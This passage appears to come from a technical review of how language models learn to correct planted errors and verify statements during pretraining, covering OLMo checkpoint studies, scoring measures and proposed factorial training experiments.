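B is ahead only when predicting its own successes, so its advantage probably comes from having the same knowledge as the model it is predicting. If its data had made it a better judge in general, it should have been ahead in both columns. This suggests that the data mix made little difference once the two models had equal ability and the same fine-tuning. But predicting success before answering is different from judging an answer, and neither mix was designed to teach checking.

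### Correcting planted errors during pretraining

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Shah, Rushton and colleagues, 2025), from the company Essential AI, is the most detailed checkpoint study. It tested 40 of the intermediate checkpoints that the Allen Institute for AI has published for OLMo 2, its family of open models. Of these, 19 came from the 7-billion-parameter model, 10 from the 13B and 11 from the 32B. All were from the first stage of pretraining, before the switch to a mid-training mix. Their training compute ranges from 1.6 × 10²¹ to 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a factor of about 700.

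The researchers gave each checkpoint a question followed by reasoning that led to a wrong answer, added the word "Wait," and let the checkpoint continue. A checkpoint succeeded if it ended with the right answer. The questions came from six existing tests: GSM8K; GSM8K-Platinum, a cleaned version of it; BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a mixed set of reasoning tasks; two CruxEval tasks about predicting a program's input or output; and TriviaQA, a trivia set.

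For GSM8K, another model added the errors by turning a correct solution into a short program, changing the program, and translating it back into words. The changes included multiplying the first quantity by two, altering a calculation, inserting a needless step and leaving out a necessary one. Seven kinds of change to 1,319 questions produced 9,070 usable items. A second version of the experiment used the checkpoint's own earlier attempt as the faulty reasoning.

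The table gives the correlation of each result with the logarithm of pretraining compute. In the last column, the result is how often the model openly questioned the earlier reasoning, whether or not it then reached the right answer.

| Task | Planted error, right final answer | Own error, right final answer | Own error, openly questioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K-Platinum | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
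| BBH | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| CruxEval, input | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CruxEval, output | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| TriviaQA | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.73 |

Checkpoints trained with more compute recovered from planted errors more often on every task. This happened without post-training or a change of data stage, so neither can explain the improvement. Among six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models also recovered more often.

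A correlation doesn't show how large the improvement was, and these correlations combine the effects of model size and training length. The same checkpoints could be used to separate those effects. The 7B model after 3.9 trillion tokens and the 13B model after 2.0 trillion had used almost the same training compute, about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. If the 13B model recovered more often, parameters would matter more than tokens for this task. A fair comparison would average several neighbouring checkpoints, because individual ones can be erratic. Shah and colleagues left one 32B checkpoint out of a plot because it was an outlier.

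The correlations for the models' own errors are much lower, partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. To test every checkpoint of a given size on the same questions, they kept only questions that all of those checkpoints had answered wrongly. This removes every question that the model learned to solve during training, and so hides much of the improvement in checking that comes from compute making the model better at solving problems. The low correlations therefore probably understate how much self-correction improves.

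The selection also leaves small and unusual sets of questions. For the 32B model, it left only 68 GSM8K questions that every checkpoint failed, and only 50 in the cleaned version of GSM8K. That is a 26% drop, although the cleaned version has only 8% fewer questions overall. Some of the 68 failures were therefore probably reasonable answers to unclear or wrongly marked questions, and more compute would not help a model correct those.

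### A correction is not a verdict

Every item in these tests contains an error, so the results don't measure how often a model would reject a correct answer. Suppose one model rejects 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, while another rejects 80% of both. These tests would give the two models the same score, even though the first is a useful verifier (*t* = 0.9, *f* = 0.2) and the second is useless (*t* = *f* = 0.2).

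This matters most for the last column of the table. A model could learn from ordinary text that objections tend to follow the word "Wait,". Shah and colleagues list "120 is not a multiple of 100" as a reflection phrase, but that complaint would fit many correct answers equally well. With more pretraining, the models might have become better at noticing mistakes, or they might just have objected more often. Adding "Wait," after correct solutions and counting how often the model abandoned them would separate these explanations.

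A right final answer is a stricter requirement, but a model can meet it by solving the problem again without judging the earlier attempt. Shah and colleagues compared "Wait," with no prompt at all and with the phrase "Wait, I made a mistake", and found that the results fit

accuracy = e · A + (1 − e) · B.

Here e is how often the model openly questions the reasoning after "Wait,". A is its accuracy when the prompt tells it that there is a mistake, and B is how often it reaches the right answer without that prompt and without openly questioning anything. Suppose the model becomes better at mathematics, so that A rises from 0.4 to 0.8 while e stays at 0.3 and B at 0.1. Accuracy then rises from 19% to 31%, although the model questions the reasoning no more often. In the experiment e also rose, but better problem solving after the model objects could still explain part of the improvement in correction.

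Another of their tests comes closer to measuring how a model judges an answer, because it needs neither a prompt nor a correction. The researchers measured the probability the model gave to the right and the wrong final answer after faulty reasoning on GSM8K-Platinum. The checkpoints favoured the wrong answer, which agrees with the reasoning before it, but the preference shrank during pretraining and almost disappeared in some 32B checkpoints. This shows that more pretraining compute made the models less swayed by faulty reasoning, but it doesn't show that they could recognise sound reasoning.

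Developers who want a model to fix its mistakes may care more about correction than about verdicts, but filtering answers depends on the verdicts.

### When OLMo 3 learned to verify a statement

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tested 105 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B on true and false statements. One hundred came from the first stage of pretraining, about 14,000 steps apart. The other five were the final checkpoint of mid-training, the final checkpoint of a later long-document stage, and three post-trained models.

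The study tested 230 facts about capitals, languages, landmarks, company headquarters and musicians, each in six formats with ten wordings. In the completion format, the model continues "The capital city of France is", while in verification it judges a whole statement true or false. A fact counted as known in a format when the model's average probability for the correct answer, adjusted for guessing, was high enough. The model counted as competent in a format at the first checkpoint where at least a quarter of the facts counted as known.

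| Format | Probability required for a fact | First competent checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | 0.6 | 70,000 steps |
| Filling in a blank | 0.6 | 70,000 steps |
| Open question | 0.6 | 85,000 steps |
| Choosing the right answer from four | 0.7 | 99,000 steps |
| Choosing the wrong answer from two | 0.8 | 868,000 steps |
| Judging a statement true or false | 0.8 | End of the long-context stage |

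If guessing gives probability c, the adjusted score for a probability p is (p − c) / (1 − c), which has to exceed 0.6. In verification, c = 0.5, so p has to exceed 0.8.

The early differences are small, since the checkpoints at 70,000, 85,000 and 99,000 steps are close together. But the model could verify answers competently only after about 1.4 million steps of ordinary pretraining and all of mid-training. For most of that time it could name capitals, and from 99,000 steps it could pick them from a list, so missing knowledge can't explain the delay in verification.

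### Compute or a change of data

Verification may appear late in training because it takes a lot of compute, or because it depends on the text or the learning rate in the later stages. Compute alone is an unlikely explanation, because the later stages add little of it. OLMo 3 7B is usually reported as trained on 5.9 trillion tokens in the first stage, 100 billion in mid-training and 50 billion in the long-context stage, so the last two stages added only about 2.5% to its compute.

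Other figures from Elhelo and colleagues also change abruptly at these stages. They calculated how much of the variation in the model's scores came from the format of the question, rather than the fact, the wording or a combination of fact and format. Format accounted for 84% near the beginning of pretraining, 60% at the end of the first stage, 36% after mid-training and 12% after the long-context stage. The share fell 24 points as compute grew a hundredfold, then 48 points as compute grew another 2.5%. If it had kept falling at the earlier rate relative to the logarithm of compute, that 2.5% would have lowered it by about a tenth of a point.

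So something about the later stages other than their compute probably made the model competent at verification. The new text is the obvious candidate, especially if it included more questions and instructions. But developers also commonly lower the learning rate in these stages, and the long-context stage changes document length. The study has only one checkpoint from the end of each stage, so it can't separate the effects of these changes or show when within a stage verification improved. Verification might even have been just below the threshold already at the end of mid-training.

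To find out, researchers could train two copies of the last first-stage checkpoint further, with the same number of tokens and the same reduction in learning rate. One copy would get the new text, and the other would get more of the old text. If both became competent at verification, the new text wouldn't be necessary.

More training on the first-stage text can still help with some kinds of judgement. The model learned to identify which of two answers was wrong during the first stage, though only at 868,000 steps, more than halfway through. A longer first stage might have been enough for it to learn verification too.

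The measure could also make the improvement look more sudden than it was. Suppose a checkpoint gives "True" a probability of 95% for every true statement and 70% for every false one. Its AUROC is 1, since every true statement scores higher than every false one. But its average probability for the correct verdict is (0.95 + 0.30)/2 = 0.625, which gives an adjusted score of 0.25, far below the threshold. If later training only made the model less inclined to answer "True", it would suddenly count as competent without getting any better at telling true statements from false ones. Calculating AUROC from the same probabilities at every checkpoint would show whether this happened.

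### Why fine-tuned models learned in the opposite order

Davidson and colleagues found the reverse order when they taught invented facts to finished models, which could verify a fact before they could recall it. The two results are compatible if verification requires both some exposure to the fact and a general ability to give true-or-false verdicts. A finished model already has the general ability and lacks only the fact, while a model at the start of pretraining lacks both.

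Take the earlier example of a model that has to see a fact 5 times to verify it and 20 times to recall it, and suppose that it also can't give useful verdicts until it has trained on 6 trillion tokens:

| Fact | Appearances per trillion tokens | Can recall it after | Can verify it after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 200 | 0.1 trillion tokens | 6 trillion tokens |
| Rare | 0.5 | 40 trillion tokens | 10 trillion tokens |

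The model learns to recall the common fact long before it can verify it, as in OLMo 3, but would verify the rare one before it could recall it, as in the fine-tuning experiments. Most of Elhelo and colleagues' facts are common. At least 219 of the 230 met the criterion in some other format too early for verification to have come first. A direct test would track less familiar facts through the late stages of pretraining, where this account predicts that verification comes before recall.

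Another explanation is that true-or-false questions are harder than multiple-choice ones. To pick a capital from four cities, a model only has to find the most plausible one, but to judge a single statement it has to decide whether that statement is plausible enough. Kadavath and colleagues saw a similar difference when they replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above". Accuracy fell considerably, and even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely. This difference in difficulty could explain why verification came so much later than multiple choice in OLMo 3. It can't explain why Davidson and colleagues' models learned to verify first, since those models also judged one candidate at a time.

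The studies also scored answers differently. Davidson and colleagues counted correct verdicts, while Elhelo and colleagues required the model to give the correct verdict a high probability. A model that always gives the correct verdict 70% probability would get a perfect score under the first method but fail under the second. Scoring the OLMo checkpoints by their more probable verdict might show verification appearing earlier in training, though it would raise the score less for a model that answers "True" to nearly everything.

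Davidson and colleagues also let their models reason before answering, and Elhelo and colleagues' work on finished models suggests that this matters. Elhelo and colleagues located small sets of parameters that a model needed for one fact in one format. In OLMo 2 7B, switching off such a set reduced accuracy on that fact and format by 29% to 89%, but changed accuracy on other formats and facts by at most 8%. Gemma 2 9B lost much less accuracy when it reasoned first, apparently because it could use what it had stored for other formats. Reasoning could therefore let a model recall a fact and compare it with the statement, which would remove the delay in verification. It wouldn't by itself put verification ahead of recall, because a model can't compare a statement with a fact it hasn't yet learned to recall.

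Fine-tuning a finished model and testing it with and without reasoning would show how much reasoning contributes. Repeating the fine-tuning on OLMo 3 checkpoints from before and after the long-context stage would test the main explanation. If the general ability to give verdicts is what matters, only the later checkpoint should be able to verify new facts before it can recall them.

### Crossing compute with data

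No checkpoint series can settle whether compute or data matters when both change at the same point. A factorial experiment can, because it trains models with every combination of the two. Let c be 0 for less compute and 1 for more, and let d be 0 for ordinary text and 1 for text enriched with checked solutions. A model's verification score is then

v = μ + β·c + γ·d + κ·c·d + ε,

where ε is the difference between runs with different seeds. The effect of compute is β with ordinary text and β + κ with enriched text. Take these invented AUROCs:

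| | Ordinary text | Enriched text |
|---|---|---|
| Less compute | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| More compute | 0.66 | 0.82 |

Extra compute adds 0.06 with ordinary text and 0.12 with enriched text. Someone comparing released models might see only the first and last cells and attribute the whole difference of 0.22 to compute.

The experiment should increase compute in two ways, since parameters and tokens may have different effects. A small version could use three kinds of run:

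| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute per run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 100 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ |
| 1 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²¹ |
| 10 billion | 100 billion | 6 × 10²¹ |

Using two data mixes and three seeds brings the total to 18 runs and 7.6 × 10²² FLOP, slightly less than the pretraining of Llama-2 7B. Each run should complete its own learning-rate decay, so that the shorter runs also produce finished models. The enriched text should replace ordinary text without adding tokens, and it should make up the same share of every run that uses it. The longer runs will then contain more checked solutions, which is part of the effect of training longer on that mix.

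The number of seeds matters most for estimating κ. If runs of one recipe differ by a standard deviation of 1.5 points in *t* − *f*, three seeds per cell give the average effect of compute a standard error of about 0.9 points. The difference between compute's effects on the two data mixes has twice that standard error, about 1.7 points, and halving it would take twelve seeds per cell. A small experiment could therefore detect a clear benefit from compute but might miss a moderate difference in that benefit between data mixes.

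The researchers would test each model before and after verification training, with every model trained on the same examples, in the same order, for the same number of steps. If extra pretraining compute helped only before this training, most of its apparent benefit would have come from making models readier to give verdicts. If it helped both before and after, the base model's unfamiliarity with the task wouldn't explain the benefit.

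All models would judge the same fixed set of answers, produced by a generator outside the experiment. The problems should be newly written, and a program should check the answers. Half of the answers should be correct, so that *t* and *f* are equally precise. Each model would also judge its own answers, to measure the total effect on self-verification. Very small models might fail at both, so the set should include problems that the smallest model can sometimes solve.

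### Several data experiments in one run

Testing many kinds of training text this way would be expensive, but some can be tested in the same run. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments while training a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens. They added fictional facts, mathematics problems, benchmark questions and other material, changing 1.8% of the tokens in total. Five of the experiments repeated earlier work that had used separate runs, and all five reproduced its findings. Together, the changes had little effect on the model's overall performance.

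In one of the new experiments, synthetic mathematics problems replaced only 0.09% of the training data. The model became significantly better at such problems and could solve some that needed more steps than any it had trained on. In another experiment, a program checked every 1,000 training steps how well the model had learned certain facts, then adjusted how often they appeared. A study of verification could use the same method to train models of different sizes until they recall a fact equally well, then compare how well they verify it. This comparison would leave out any benefit of compute that comes through recall.

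Researchers could study checking by randomly dividing 40 kinds of problem into two groups and adding checked solutions to the training data for only one group. They would then compare the two groups within a single model, so compute, parameters, seed and learning rate would be identical. Bordt and Pawelczyk made the same changes to the data at three model sizes (179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters). A similar series would show whether larger models learn more from checked solutions, and it would need one training run per size instead of two.

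Learning to check one kind of problem probably helps with others, so a comparison within one model can understate the benefit. Suppose the added solutions raise AUROC by 0.10 on the problems they cover and by 0.06 on the rest. Comparing the two groups of problems would show a benefit of only 0.04. Comparing the model with a separate run that had no added solutions would show the full 0.10. Bordt and Pawelczyk had such a baseline in the original OLMo 2 model.

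Several experiments in one run can also interfere with each other. Bordt and Pawelczyk propose testing for this beforehand by continuing the training of an existing model with the planned changes. They found negligible interference among their ten experiments, which mostly targeted unrelated behaviours. Their test also detected known dependencies between benchmarks. Two experiments that taught a model to judge answers would be more likely to interfere than a privacy test and a set of fictional facts.

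Sharing a run also can't replace the comparison of compute levels, because every experiment in the run has the same compute and depends on the same seed. The models in this study were small, too. With 210 billion tokens, the 2.7-billion-parameter model would take 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than the smallest model in Kadavath and colleagues' series. Kadavath and colleagues left out smaller models because they did poorly on many of the tests.
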